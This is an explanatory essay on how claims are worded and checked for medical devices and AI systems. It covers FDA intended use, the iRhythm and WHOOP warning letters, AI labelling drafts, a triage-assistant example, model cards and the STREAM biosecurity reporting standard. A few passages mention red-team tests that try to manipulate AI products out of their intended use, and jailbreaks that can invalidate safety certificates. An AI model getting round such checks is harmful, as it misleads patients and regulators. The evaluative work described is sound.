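Makers of medical devices write their own claims, unlike auditors, who take most of theirs from a rulebook. In the United States, their wording helps determine what they are legally selling. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) authorises a device for particular uses, and a company that advertises it for another use may need a new authorisation, even if it has not changed the device.

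### Intended use

A device's intended use is the purpose for which its maker offers it. Under the federal regulation *§ 801.4 Meaning of intended uses* (eCFR), it depends on the "objective intent" of the people legally responsible for the label. The FDA can infer that intent from labels, advertising and spoken statements, as well as from the product's design and how the company distributes it, so a company can't settle the question by declaring what it intended.

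Suppose a company sells a wristband that measures runners' pulses to help them pace themselves. This is probably a wellness product, which the FDA mostly leaves alone. If the company then claims on its website that the band "detects atrial fibrillation", an irregular heartbeat that can lead to strokes, it is offering the same band to diagnose a disease, and the FDA would regulate it as a medical device.

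Doctors may use an authorised device for purposes that are not on its label. According to the eCFR, the company's knowledge of such use does not by itself give the device a new intended use. An advertisement encouraging the practice could be evidence of a new intended use.

A device label splits the claim into several parts. The table shows what these parts might look like for an imaginary adhesive patch meant to detect atrial fibrillation.

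| Part of the label | Purpose | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Indications | The condition and the patients the device is for | "For adults with suspected atrial fibrillation." |
| Contraindications | Situations in which the risk clearly outweighs any benefit | "Do not use on patients with a pacemaker." |
| Warnings | Serious hazards and how to avoid them | "The patch does not call for help. If you have chest pain, call an ambulance." |
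| Performance summary | What happened in testing | "In a study of 400 adults, the patch detected 90% of cases and gave false alarms in 5% of patients without the condition." |

The indications and contraindications define the scope of the claim, the performance summary gives its strength, and the warnings describe some of the remaining uncertainty. A company that prints only "detects atrial fibrillation" on the box leaves out nearly all of this information.

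### Cleared, granted and approved

"FDA-cleared" and "FDA-approved" refer to different legal routes that require different evidence, but companies often use the terms interchangeably to describe a device.

| Word | Route | What the company must show | Usual evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cleared | 510(k) notification | The device is "substantially equivalent" to one already legally on sale | A comparison with the older device and laboratory tests, sometimes with clinical data |
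| Granted | De Novo request | A new kind of device with low to moderate risk is safe and effective enough under the controls the FDA sets | The company's own tests, often including clinical data |
| Approved | Premarket approval | A high-risk device is safe and effective for its intended use | Clinical studies, along with a review of how the company makes the device |

For the second and third routes, the legal standard is "reasonable assurance" of safety and effectiveness. A device meets the safety half of the standard if its probable benefits outweigh its probable risks when people use it as the label directs, so an approved device can still cause serious harm to some patients. Auditors also use the term "reasonable assurance", but with a different meaning.

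Clearance is a comparative claim, so it shows at most that a new device is no worse than an old one. The company can then use the new device as the comparison for its next one. Most of the AI-enabled devices that the FDA has authorised went through clearance.

US law also restricts how companies may advertise a clearance. Under 21 CFR 807.97 (FindLaw, *§ 21.807.97 Misbranding by reference to premarket notification*), a finding of equivalence "does not in any way denote official approval of the device". A company illegally misbrands a device if it gives the impression that complying with the notification rules amounts to official approval. The maker of a cleared heart patch could write "FDA-cleared for adults with suspected atrial fibrillation", but not "FDA-approved".

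Device companies must register with the FDA, but registration involves no judgement about their products. According to the FDA's *Labeling Requirements Misbranding*, a company may not use its registration number to suggest official approval. Until 1997, even the makers of approved devices could not mention the approval in their labels or advertising.

The rule stops companies from using the wrong word, but patients can still misunderstand the label. Someone who sees "FDA-cleared" on a box could easily take it to mean that the FDA has tested the device and found that it works well.

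### Misleading claims in Europe

Article 7 of the European Union's Medical Device Regulation prohibits claims that may mislead users or patients about a device's intended purpose, safety or performance. It applies to labels, instructions and advertising, and covers names, trademarks and pictures as well as text. A company can break the rule in four ways:

- attributing functions or properties to the device that it does not have
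- creating a false impression about treatment, diagnosis or the device's functions
- failing to tell people about a likely risk of using the device as intended
- suggesting uses outside the intended purpose for which the device went through its conformity assessment, the check that it meets EU requirements

The third item covers omissions. US law also treats some omissions as misbranding, so the two systems overlap considerably. They differ more in how they identify a device's purpose. The EU definition relies on what the manufacturer writes in its label, instructions, promotional material and clinical evaluation, while the FDA may also infer the purpose from the product's design.

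### iRhythm's heart monitor

iRhythm Technologies, a Californian company, makes the Zio AT, a patch that records a patient's heartbeat for up to 14 days and sends irregular rhythms to a monitoring centre. In the FDA's *Warning Letter iRhythm Technologies, Inc. MARCS-CMS 643474* (2023), the agency compared the clearance with the company's marketing.

The FDA had cleared iRhythm's patch for long-term monitoring of adults, but "not intended for use on critical care patients". The agency said this limited the patch to patients who did not need real-time monitoring. iRhythm's website and documents described "near real-time monitoring" for "high-risk patients" and notifications that could arrive "immediately". They also called the patch a "mobile cardiac telemetry monitor", which doctors use to catch dangerous heart rhythms quickly in patients outside hospital.

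FDA inspectors visited the company's site in Cypress, California, in July and August 2022. They found that the patch could send only 100 events triggered by the patient and 500 that it detected automatically. After that, it stopped sending data for review. The second limit averages about 36 transmissions a day over 14 days. Patients with frequent irregular rhythms would reach that limit first, so the patch was most likely to stop reporting on some of the patients for whom "near real-time" mattered most.

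The instructions for doctors did not mention the limit. When the device was near the limit, a small alert appeared on a report, with no explanation of what it meant or what to do. iRhythm had received complaints about the problem since at least 2019. The inspectors found that these complaints involved two deaths, as well as serious irregular rhythms that nobody had reported to the patients' doctors. The FDA's letter does not establish that the limit caused the deaths.

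iRhythm offered to remove "high-risk" and to replace "near real-time monitoring" with "near real time cardiac event monitoring". The FDA rejected the new phrase because it still implied timely warnings of life-threatening rhythms. The agency judged the wording by what a doctor would expect from it, and a doctor would probably expect much the same from either version. The company also argued that the transmission limit was a feature of the design, not a defect. The FDA replied that the design assumed patients would rarely reach the limit, and the complaints showed that they reached it more often than expected.

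iRhythm had also changed the device without a new clearance. In September 2019 it adjusted an algorithm and recorded that this would not significantly affect any clinical outcome. The FDA objected that such a change could cause the device to miss irregular rhythms, so the company needed clinical data to show that the device still performed as well as before. The original clearance could not support claims about the altered version.

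After the inspection, iRhythm reviewed 999,328 complaints from about three and a half years and sent the FDA 13 reports of possible harm or malfunction. The FDA identified two more complaints that the company should have reported. Despite its size, the review was therefore weak evidence that the company had found every case.

AI Analytics' *FDA recall Z-0183-2023* records that the company updated its manual and patient pamphlet to disclose the limits. In 2024 the FDA cleared the earlier design changes, then further changes and new labelling, according to MedTech Dive. The device stayed on sale throughout. But MarketBeat (2026) reported that the warning letter was still open at the end of April 2026 and a Justice Department inquiry was still active.

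Investors also sued, alleging that the company had misled them about the device. A judge of the US District Court for the Northern District of California let them pursue claims about the device's timeliness, accuracy and suitability for high-risk patients, but dismissed those about calling it a mobile cardiac telemetry device, a description the FDA had treated as evidence of an unauthorised use. A phrase can therefore break device rules without supporting an investor's claim of fraud. The court's *Notice of (I) Pendency of Class Action and Proposed Settlement* describes a $45 million settlement, in which iRhythm and its chief executive deny wrongdoing. The judge gave it preliminary approval in July 2026 and scheduled a hearing on final approval for November.

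### WHOOP's blood-pressure feature

The Blood Pressure Insights feature on WHOOP fitness bands estimates a user's blood pressure each morning from heart rate and blood flow during sleep. The user must first calibrate it once with an ordinary cuff. According to SGB Media's *Whoop Gets a Win for BPI Feature*, WHOOP trained its model on more than 32,000 sleep sessions from over 11,000 members and checked the results against clinical readings.

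The FDA had cleared WHOOP's separate heart-rhythm feature but had not authorised the blood-pressure feature for any use. The company's website nevertheless offered "daily systolic and diastolic blood pressure estimations" and gave the feature as an example of "medical-grade health & performance insights". The agency reviewed the website and an accompanying article, and held two calls with the company in May 2025. In July, it set out its case in *Warning Letter WHOOP, Inc. MARCS-CMS 709755* (2025).

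WHOOP replied that the feature helped people understand their sleep and performance and did not diagnose anything. US law excludes software from the device rules if it is meant to encourage a healthy lifestyle and is unrelated to diagnosing or treating disease. The company argued that its feature met this description, and it displayed disclaimers to that effect.

The FDA had three main answers:

1. Measuring blood pressure is inherently associated with diagnosing high or low blood pressure. The agency had regulated other blood-pressure monitors as devices even when their labels did not mention a diagnosis.
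2. The design supported the same conclusion, because a green, yellow and orange gauge showed users a target range.
3. The disclaimers could not outweigh the product's basic function, and there was evidence that people were using it to monitor their hypertension.

The agency also explained how a wrong reading could cause harm. Someone with high blood pressure might see falsely low figures at home and conclude that the high reading at the doctor's office was due to nerves. They might then go without treatment and have a stroke.

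The letter's strongest point was probably about how people used the feature. A disclaimer is meant to change how people use a product, so evidence that they ignore the disclaimer counts against it. The argument that blood pressure is inherently diagnostic is more debatable, because people also use heart rate and body weight both for fitness and to detect disease. In *Blood Pressure Rising*, the device lawyers Gonzalez, Petrikovsky and Newberger (2025) called the letter an aggressive approach to a wellness product.

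WHOOP refused to disable the feature, according to Bloomberg Law's *Whoop Refuses to Pull Blood Pressure Tool After FDA Warning* (2025). The company had named its new band the Whoop MG, short for "medical grade". Article 7 covers names, so a European regulator could ask whether the name alone was misleading.

The dispute ended in June 2026 with the FDA's *Closeout Letter WHOOP, Inc. MARCS-CMS 709755* (2026). WHOOP had changed the feature and its labelling, and the FDA had loosened its wellness policy in January. The agency wrote that it did not intend to enforce the device requirements for the modified feature, and that the decision did not cover other products or later changes. It did not find that the original wording was acceptable or that the estimates were accurate.

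iRhythm overclaimed by promising prompt monitoring from a device that could stop transmitting. But a company can break US device law even with a claim that its evidence fully supports. In WHOOP's case, the FDA did not dispute the accuracy of the company's estimates, only whether it could offer them without authorisation.

### What changed in January 2026

In the 2025 letter, the FDA told WHOOP that estimating blood pressure was not a low-risk function and could not come under its wellness policy. According to SGB Media, the January guidance says that blood-pressure measurements need not be regulated as medical devices when people use them solely for wellness. This changed the policy on the point that the company and the agency had disputed. A product with a purpose such as diagnosing hypertension is still a medical device.

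At the same time, the FDA revised its policy on decision-support software, which gives doctors and nurses recommendations about patients. A 2016 law had already exempted some of this software from the device rules, provided that it does not analyse medical images or signals and that clinicians can review the basis for each recommendation themselves. The FDA's 2022 policy generally treated software that gave a single specific recommendation as a device. Under the 2026 policy, the FDA does not intend to enforce the device rules for such software when only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other conditions.

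Both changes let companies make more claims without the FDA first reviewing the evidence. General advertising law still applies to these claims, but a buyer can't assume that a regulator has looked at the test results. Hospitals already use software that falls outside the device rules, including Epic's model for predicting sepsis.

### What the FDA asks AI labels to include

In January 2025 the FDA published draft recommendations for AI-enabled devices, *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions*. The law firm King & Spalding lists the proposed contents of a label in *FDA Releases Draft Guidance on Submission Recommendations for AI-Enabled Device Software Functions*. The FDA wants companies to write labels in a format and at a reading level that suit the device's users.

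| Topic | What the label should cover |
|---|---|
| How the device works | That it uses AI, the model's inputs, outputs and architecture, and how far it automates a task |
| Evidence | The data used to develop the model, the performance data and the performance measures |
| Limits | All known limitations |
| Use | Installation, operation, any settings the customer can change, and information for patients and caregivers |
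| Interpretation | Measures or visual displays that put an output in context |
| After sale | How the company or customer monitors performance |

These entries would prevent several kinds of overclaim. For the imaginary heart patch, a description of the development data might show that nearly all the patients were over 60. A clinic could learn from an entry on automation whether a technician checks each alarm before a doctor sees it. If the clinic can adjust the alarm's sensitivity, the label should also give the setting that produced the 90% detection rate, since that rate may not apply at other settings.

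The FDA recommends using a model card to present this information. One appendix of the draft contains an example card, and another shows a card inside a 510(k) summary, a public document about a cleared device. AI developers usually publish model cards voluntarily and choose what to put in them. But a card in a device's labelling has legal consequences, because a device with false or misleading labelling is misbranded. This gives the company a reason to keep the card accurate, though it may also encourage lawyers to fill it with limitations too general to be useful to doctors.

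The recommendations are not binding, and the FDA marked the draft "Not for Implementation". For the fiscal year that ended in September 2026, the FDA put the final version on its B-list of documents to publish only if resources allow. It is therefore safest to treat the recommendations as a proposal until the FDA issues a final version. A vendor that advertises "FDA-compliant AI labelling" because it followed the draft would be overclaiming.

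### Accurate labels and different patients

A label can report a study accurately and still mislead a hospital about how the device will perform there. Suppose the researchers tested the heart patch at a specialist clinic, where 20% of the patients had atrial fibrillation. A general hospital uses the patch on adults with suspected atrial fibrillation, as the label directs, but only 4% of them have it.

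The share of alarms that are correct is

correct alarms / all alarms = *sp* / (*sp* + *f*(1 − *p*))

Here *s* is the share of real cases that the patch detects, *f* is the false alarm rate among patients without the condition, and *p* is the share of patients who have it. The label gives *s* = 90% and *f* = 5%. The table shows the result for 1,000 patients in each place, assuming both rates stay the same.

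| | Specialist clinic | General hospital |
|---|---|---|
| Patients with atrial fibrillation | 200 | 40 |
| Cases the patch detects | 180 | 36 |
| False alarms | 40 | 48 |
| Share of alarms that are correct | 82% | 43% |

Every figure on the label is still true, but more than half of the hospital's alarms are false. Staff who expected four out of five alarms to be correct may start to ignore them.

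The detection and false alarm rates may also change. Patients at a specialist clinic might have longer episodes, which are easier to detect. If the patch caught only 70% of cases at the general hospital and gave false alarms in 10% of the other patients, just 23% of its alarms would be correct.

A hospital can correct for the first problem with arithmetic if the label gives both rates and the hospital knows how common the condition is among its patients. The second problem requires a local test. If a hospital tried the patch on 60 of its own patients with atrial fibrillation and the patch missed none, the hospital could put an upper bound of about 5% on the miss rate. But if only 4% of its patients have the condition, it would need to monitor about 1,500 people to find those 60, and would need another reliable way to identify cases the patch missed.

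Few small hospitals could afford that. The manufacturer could combine results from many customers and publish them by type of hospital. A buyer would learn more from those results than from further detail about the original study. The FDA's proposed entry on performance monitoring is a step toward this, but a plan to monitor the device does not yet show how it performs.

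## One AI claim written under three conventions

The vendor of the triage assistant wants to write "The assistant does not miss emergencies." Its evidence is that version 1.0 flagged all 600 emergencies in a test on English notes from two hospitals. If those cases were a fair sample, the miss rate there is probably no higher than 0.5%. A safety engineer, an accountant and a device maker would each make a different claim from this evidence and ask the vendor for different further work.

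### As an assurance case

The patients in most danger are those whom both the assistant and the nurses overlook, so a safety engineer might start with a claim about both:

- **Claim:** At hospitals A and B, version 1.0 and the nurses together overlook at most one emergency in 1,000.
  - **Sub-claim 1:** Version 1.0 fails to flag at most 0.5% of emergencies.
    - **Evidence:** It flagged all 600 emergencies in the test.
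    - **Side-claim:** The 600 cases are a random sample of all emergencies at the two hospitals.
  - **Sub-claim 2:** Nurses recognise at least 80% of the emergencies that version 1.0 does not flag.
    - **Evidence:** None yet.
  - **Side-claim:** The notes are in English, and neither the assistant nor the way staff write notes has changed since the test.

If the assistant misses 0.5% of emergencies and the nurses overlook 20% of those, together they overlook 0.5% × 20%, or 0.1%. The case has at least three open defeaters:

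- Unless staff overlooked some emergencies at the time, so that the test left out the hardest ones.
- Unless the assistant flags so many other patients that nurses stop rereading the notes it does not flag.
- Unless the company that supplies the underlying model changes it without telling the vendor.

The top claim is therefore unsupported for now. Doctors could address the first defeater by following up a random sample of everyone who came to the two emergency departments. A trial on ordinary patients would show how often the assistant raises false alarms, and a contract could require the model version to stay the same.

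Sub-claim 2 is harder to support. In a simulation, the vendor could hide the flags on some emergencies and see whether nurses recognise them anyway. If they recognised 14 out of 14, the upper bound on the share they overlook would be about 20%. But the 14 cases would have to resemble the ones the assistant misses, and since it has not missed any, nobody knows what those look like. Even if they did, each of the two bounds would hold with 95% confidence, so adding the two 5% doubts would leave only 90% confidence in the top claim.

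### As an assurance conclusion

An accountant would first ask for criteria. The IAASB's *ISAE 3000 (Revised)* (2013), the international standard on which the assurance standard is based, rules out vague descriptions of expectations as criteria. The vendor might count a case as an emergency if two independent doctors judged that the patient needed treatment within 15 minutes, and as missed if the assistant had not flagged the patient within five minutes of the first note.

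| Level | Conclusion |
|---|---|
| Limited assurance | "Based on the work we describe below, nothing has come to our attention that causes us to believe that version 1.0 missed materially more than 0.5% of emergencies at hospitals A and B between January and June." |
| Reasonable assurance | "In our opinion, version 1.0 flagged at least 99.5% of emergencies at hospitals A and B between January and June, in all material respects." |

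For limited assurance, the accountant might ask how the vendor identified the emergencies, recalculate the totals and have a doctor recheck some cases. The report should normally summarize this work in more detail than a reasonable assurance report would.

For reasonable assurance, the accountant would probably draw a fresh sample from all patients, flagged or not, and have independent doctors judge each one. If one patient in 20 is an emergency, finding 600 emergencies means reviewing about 12,000 patients. After a single miss, the accountant would need more cases before signing. They would also have to examine how the vendor controls changes to the program, and could not rely only on what its staff say.

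If the hospitals refused to release the records, the vendor could not switch to limited assurance, because under the IAASB's rules a lack of evidence is not an acceptable reason to move to the lower level. The accountant should also be wary if the vendor has customers at ten hospitals and asks for a report on only the two with the best results.

Both conclusions are in the past tense, so a hospital that buys the assistant in July would have to decide for itself whether the results from January to June still apply.

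### As a device label

The FDA already regulates a similar kind of software that reads scans. It set out the rules in *Classification of the Radiological Computer Aided Triage and Notification Software* (2020), after the company Viz.ai applied to sell a product called ContaCT. Such software alerts clinicians to urgent images but does not remove any case from the queue, and ordinary care remains the default for every patient. The triage assistant reads notes, so it would not belong to this class, but the rules are a useful template for its label:

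- **Indication:** "Version 1.0 notifies emergency department nurses of adults whose English-language notes suggest that they need immediate treatment. Nurses must assess every patient in the usual way, with or without a flag."
- **Warnings:** "The assistant can miss emergencies. Do not delay an assessment because a patient has no flag. Unfamiliar abbreviations may make the assistant less accurate."
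- **Performance:** "In a test of 600 emergencies from two hospitals, version 1.0 missed none. We have not measured how often it flags patients who are not emergencies."

The last sentence is honest, but it would probably get an application rejected under rules like these. Makers of the scan software must show that it provides effective triage, for example by getting clinicians to urgent images sooner. The FDA also lists the risk that an alert for one patient pushes others down the queue, so the triage vendor would need to measure how long unflagged patients wait.

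The test must also include enough cases from each important subgroup for a separate estimate and confidence interval. If only 30 of the 600 patients had strokes, the upper bound on the rate of missed strokes would be about 10%, not 0.5%. The vendor has not reported its test patients' ages either, so its use of the word "adults" needs evidence too.

### The three conventions compared

| | Assurance case | Assurance conclusion | Device label |
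|---|---|---|---|
| **Who controls the words** | The organisation that builds or runs the system | Standard-setters fix the form, and the accountant fills it in | The maker, within limits set by law and the FDA's authorisation |
| **Grades of strength** | No fixed scale, though the claim can include a probability | Two levels of assurance | No scale of confidence, though the label reports test results |
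| **How scope is fixed** | Side-claims and stated assumptions | Named criteria, subject and dates | Indications and contraindications |
| **How doubt is shown** | Open defeaters and residual doubts | The level of assurance, the summary of work and any "except for" | Warnings, limitations and confidence intervals |
| **When evidence is missing** | The claim and every claim above it are unsupported | The accountant qualifies the conclusion, disclaims one or withdraws | The FDA can refuse to authorise the use |
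| **When the claim expires** | When an assumption fails | It covers only the stated dates, and the accountant need not keep checking | No fixed date, but a significant change can require a new authorisation |
| **Who can punish misuse** | A regulator, if the law requires a case; otherwise perhaps only a customer with a contract | Professional bodies and audit regulators can punish the accountant | The FDA and the courts can act against the maker |

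The vendor could not write "does not miss emergencies" under any of the three conventions. The conventions could also be combined. A night-shift nurse needs the warning on the label, while the hospital manager would want an outsider to have checked the figure beside it. Only the assurance case shows that the hospital's safety also depends on nurses, whom nobody has tested.

The triage assistant is an easy example because it does one job. A general-purpose model may write code, answer medical questions and operate other programs, so each convention lacks something it needs.

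### Criteria and materiality

Brundage and colleagues write that there are no universally accepted criteria for auditing frontier AI that are detailed enough. Experts also disagree about how much a model's abilities must change before an auditor should reassess it. Accountants can add up errors in pounds, but AI failures such as a wrong date, a leaked password and instructions for a weapon have no common unit.

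Accountants already work without established criteria. Under the IAASB's standard, a developer may write its own, as long as those criteria do not mislead readers. The accountant can also report on one narrow aspect. For example, in a sample conclusion from Brundage and colleagues, the auditor has rerun a company's capability tests and confirmed that the company followed its own release procedure.

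Materiality can also be non-monetary. The IAASB gives the example of an accountant judging whether a hospital's emergency department offers value for money, based on its speed, quality, patient numbers and costs. If the department narrowly fails on one of the four, the accountant must use judgement. An AI auditor could set a separate threshold for each kind of harm, treating a single usable set of weapon instructions as material but tolerating wrong dates in 1% of answers.

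This reply works well for claims about what a developer did, and less well for claims that a model is safe. A developer could write a lax release procedure and get a clean opinion for following it. Accountants are supposed to reject criteria that omit anything likely to affect readers' decisions. But Feakins and colleagues note that it is still unclear which hazardous events developers should identify for a frontier system, so two careful auditors could disagree about what the criteria omit.

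### A bounded use

A label needs a set of uses narrow enough to test. Aldo Badano, an FDA division director, told the agency's advisers that open-ended inputs and outputs make it hard to define a product's intended use, according to RAPS, a society for regulatory specialists. Developers often respond by excluding uses. *Evidence Synthesis of the Ethical and Legal Challenges of Generative Artificial Intelligence* notes that general-purpose models carry disclaimers against using them for clinical decisions, yet the public increasingly relies on them for health decisions. In the WHOOP case, the FDA was not persuaded by a disclaimer that users ignored.

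In an August 2026 discussion paper, the FDA offered the best reply so far. It suggested evaluating the finished product as people will use it, "and not the foundation model standing alone" (quoted in RAPS's *FDA seeks feedback on framework for regulating GenAI devices*). The foundation model is the general-purpose model inside the product. The agency would assess a product much as doctors are assessed, by testing a range of skills instead of every possible case and then checking performance in realistic clinical settings.

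Innolitics' *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026) describes a proposed test of whether a product stays within its intended use. Evaluators would try to trick or manipulate the product into leaving that use, and check whether long conversations drift outside it. A product would also do badly if it refused too many legitimate requests.

This approach should work for the triage assistant, which takes notes and returns flags, and perhaps for a chatbot sold only to help people manage diabetes. It is less convincing for products with a wider range of uses. A medical exam can test only a sample of a doctor's skills because a doctor who can treat pneumonia can almost certainly read a thermometer. A model's abilities are less even, so success on the sampled skills is weaker evidence about the others.

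The approach also leaves out general-purpose chatbots, which many people use for medical advice. The FDA's *Generative Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Digital Mental Health Medical Devices* (2025) records that the agency's advisers set aside broadly available AI tools when they met in November 2025 to discuss AI devices for mental health. A developer can label particular products built on its model, but nobody yet knows how to write an indication for the model itself.

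### A stable system

An assurance case covers the system its authors examined, but developers often change AI products after release, and outsiders may not be able to tell. *Embracing Large Language Models for Medical Applications, Part II* points out that some vendors do not disclose a detailed version number.

A developer can respond by making the claim conditional. Brundage and colleagues want each certificate to name the model version, safety settings and form of deployment it depends on, and to stop being valid if any of these changes materially. Under a predetermined change control plan, the FDA agrees in advance to certain updates to a device, so its maker does not need a new authorisation for each one. In June 2026 the FDA (2026) published an order for a class of imaging software that comes with such a plan.

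These plans work best when the maker controls the changes. The FDA is still asking how makers should detect and evaluate changes to another company's model, according to Arnold & Porter's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026).

For the triage assistant, conditional claims mostly solve the problem. The vendor can specify the model version in the contract and repeat its test after every update. However, repeating the test would catch only large changes, because a version that missed one emergency in 1,000 would still pass more than half the time.

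Monitoring the assistant in hospitals could reveal smaller changes. Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper* (2026) reports that the FDA has asked whether it could accept more uncertainty before a product goes on sale in return for robust monitoring afterwards. Innolitics, a consultancy that works for device makers, favours this trade because monitoring catches failures that no earlier study could predict. That is an advantage, but monitoring finds those failures in patients, so the label would have to state more uncertainty at launch.

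For a general-purpose model, conditional claims are only a partial solution. Readers learn when to stop relying on an old claim but don't get a new one. The moderate-assurance audit that Brundage and colleagues propose takes months, so a developer that changed its filters every two weeks would rarely have a valid certificate, unless auditors agreed on which changes were too small to matter. A claim can also become false without any change to the system, if someone publishes a new jailbreak. A certificate therefore needs an expiry date as well as a list of the changes that would invalidate it.

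## Claims in model cards and vendor documentation

AI developers largely decide for themselves what to claim in a model card or system card. They have no equivalent of an auditor's standard opinion or a medical device's indications for use.

In 2019, Margaret Mitchell and eight colleagues proposed the model card in *Model Cards for Model Reporting*. One of their sample cards, for a program that detects smiles in photographs, gave separate error rates for men and women and for younger and older people.

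Developers later expanded the model card format to cover the product built around the model, as Khuu, Lacroix and colleagues describe in *Safety First! Modelling Requirements from GPT-5 System Card using Lightweight Safety Models*. OpenAI's 2020 card for GPT-3 was one page long, and its 2023 card for GPT-4 was 60 pages. Anthropic's card for Claude Opus 4.6 has more than 200 pages.

Most models get far less documentation. *A Large-Scale Measurement of AI Bill of Materials Completeness in Hugging Face* (2026) examined machine-readable records for about 98,000 models on Hugging Face, a site where developers share models. About 17% of the records listed technical limitations, and 10% contained a safety risk assessment. The field for intended use was empty in every record, so the method probably missed information that developers had written in ordinary prose, and the true figures may be higher.

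### How many claims have support

In 2026, Mahule's *From Claims to Compliance* analysed 412 claims about safety, evaluation and alignment from 68 Hugging Face model cards and 24 reports from HELM, a Stanford project that tests many models on the same benchmarks. It rated each claim on a three-point scale aligned with OECD principles.

| | Well supported | In between | Unsubstantiated |
|---|---|---|---|
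| All claims | 38.1% | 41.8% | 20.1% |
| Safety claims | 26.3% | 45.6% | 28.1% |

An unsubstantiated claim may still be true, so these rates don't measure how many claims are false. They also don't measure how often developers make unsubstantiated claims, because outside evaluators write the HELM reports.

The study gives an interval of 33.5% to 42.8% for the share of well-supported claims, almost exactly what one would calculate for 412 independent claims. But the claims came from only 92 documents, and how many of a card's claims are well supported probably depends on how careful its author was. If claims from the same document were even modestly correlated (a *ρ* of 0.2), the 412 claims would provide about as much information as 240 independent ones, and the interval would widen to roughly 32% to 44%. Even the wider interval would not account for any disagreement about how to apply the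 scale.

Chaudhury's *From Claim to Check* applied a stricter test, which was whether a reader could validate a claim using only what the developer released with it. Of 61 claims from 12 developers, 21% passed. The usual obstacles were ambiguous wording, incomplete descriptions of the test and lack of access to what the evaluators had used. The sample is small, but both studies indicate that readers must take most claims at least partly on trust.

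### The requirements behind a card

A claim that a model does well on a safety test means little unless the reader knows how well it needed to do. Khuu and colleagues therefore identified 74 claims in OpenAI's card for GPT-5 and inferred 22 requirements that the claims seemed meant to satisfy.

The support was uneven. Of the 74 claims, 29 concerned the requirement that GPT-5 have little or no ability to help with chemical or biological weapons, and only one concerned fairness. OpenAI reported the model's results on a bias benchmark but did not define fairness, so a reader cannot tell what score would have been unfair. On emotional dependency, OpenAI described planned research rather than a finding about the model.

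OpenAI discussed chemical and biological risks under one heading, but most of its evidence about the model's abilities concerned biology. For chemistry, it relied on a single threshold assessment and on its safeguards.

Many of the inferred requirements were comparative, such as producing fewer false statements than earlier models, so a model could meet them and still make many errors.

The researchers reconstructed the 22 requirements from the card, and some look doubtful. One is that GPT-5 should "maximize its self-improvement capabilities within a defined scope", although OpenAI tracks self-improvement as a danger. Three experts read the card this way, which is also evidence that its wording was unclear. The detailed study covers only one card, so it cannot show how common these problems are.

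### What STREAM asks for

In *STREAM (ChemBio)*, McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025) propose a standard for reporting tests of whether a model could help someone make chemical or biological weapons. They consulted 23 experts from government, universities, civil society and AI companies. The standard has 28 criteria in six groups.

| Group | What the developer should report |
|---|---|
| Threat relevance (3) | The capability and threat the test concerns; which results would show that the capability is present or absent; a sample question and answer |
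| Test construction and grading (9) | The number of questions; the answer format and scoring method; how someone wrote and checked the grading criteria. **For human graders:** who they were; how they graded; how often they agreed. **For an automated grader:** the model it used; how it graded; whether anyone compared it with other graders |
| Elicitation (3) | The exact model version; which safeguards were active, and any changes to the elicitation; how the testers tried to bring out the model's full ability |
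| Model performance (3) | Representative scores, such as the mean and maximum; the uncertainty and the number of runs; results under other test conditions |
| Baseline (5) | **With a human comparison:** who took part; their scores and how their test differed; how the testers elicited their performance. **Without one:** why it was unsuitable or impractical; another point of comparison |
| Interpretation (5) | The overall conclusion and the evidence for it; what would have shown it to be wrong, and whether the developer registered this in advance; predictions for the near future; the time allowed for interpreting results before release; notable disagreements |

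The second criterion helps most in turning a score into a calibrated claim. In McCaslin and colleagues' example, a developer sets a threshold of 60% on a multiple-choice test of laboratory troubleshooting before running it. A lower score would be strong evidence that the model lacks expert-level skill, because science undergraduates score 60% and real laboratory work is harder. A higher score would be only minor evidence that the model has that skill.

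A developer earns a full point, half a point or nothing on each criterion, and gets no credit for information that appears only in another document, such as the paper that introduced the benchmark. If some details are too dangerous to publish, the developer can share them with an independent body, which then publishes a statement about them.

The standard covers only the quality of reporting, so a developer could get full marks for honestly reporting a poor test. McCaslin and colleagues warn against using the standard to judge whether a model is safe.

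Companies may also disagree about what is safe to publish. In *Preliminary Reporting Tiers for AI-Bio Safety Evaluations*, the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, proposed publishing a study's main findings and limitations but generally restricting fully specified threat models and in-depth methods to trusted networks. Readers would then get the conclusion without some of the details needed to check it, which makes the independent body's statement much more important.

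### Three reports compared with STREAM

*What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (Reed, McCaslin and Righetti, October 2025) applied the standard to reports on OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro. The reports all predate the standard.

Because some criteria are alternatives, 23 were left to compare. Eight were fully met by at least one report, another eight were met only partly, and seven were not met by any report. No report gave a sample question, described elicitation in full or specified concretely what evidence would have overturned its conclusions.

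Individual tests met fewer criteria than these totals suggest. The best-documented test in each report at least partly met 5 of 19 applicable criteria for Gemini, 11 of 20 for o3 and 11 of 23 for Opus 4.

Three examples show how an omission can change what a reader concludes:

- **No human comparison:** Google compared Gemini 2.5 Pro with its earlier models, so readers could see that it had improved. When Reed and colleagues added experts' scores from other papers, the model beat the experts on three of six tests and was plausibly level on the rest. The expert scores for one test came from a harder version.
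- **An easier test:** OpenAI reported that o3 and its predecessor o1 both scored 59% on a virology test in which each question had one correct choice. In the version that the test's makers recommend, a model must pick every correct choice. There o3 scored 44% and o1 scored 35%, so the easier version had hidden an improvement.
- **No sample question:** Anthropic used a private set of 33 questions about biological weapons. Without an example, readers could not tell whether the model had to recall facts or plan a series of steps.

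The first two omissions made the models look less capable than they were, and understating a dangerous ability makes a model look safer than it is.

Reed and colleagues chose companies that were already among the most open, and others had published little or nothing to compare. They sent their assessments to the companies for comment, but some ratings still depended on judgement. It seemed to them that reporting was becoming more detailed.

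A report on OpenAI's GPT-5.5 by the testing organisation SecureBio shows that an evaluator can cover several of the criteria briefly. SecureBio reports testing two pre-release versions from 2 to 9 April 2026 with the biological content filters switched off. The model beat all the expert scores on fixed questions, but SecureBio called the model's strong results on longer practical tasks less conclusive.

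### Evaluation Cards

STREAM relies on someone to read each report. Ghosh, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation Cards*, automate part of the work by gathering published scores into one database and attaching four signals to them. (Dhar, Sánchez Villegas and colleagues (2025), in *EvalCards*, had proposed a separate format with a similar name.)

| Signal | Question for the reader | Main limit |
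|---|---|---|
| Reproducibility | Did the evaluator give the basic settings needed to rerun the test? | It checks only a few settings |
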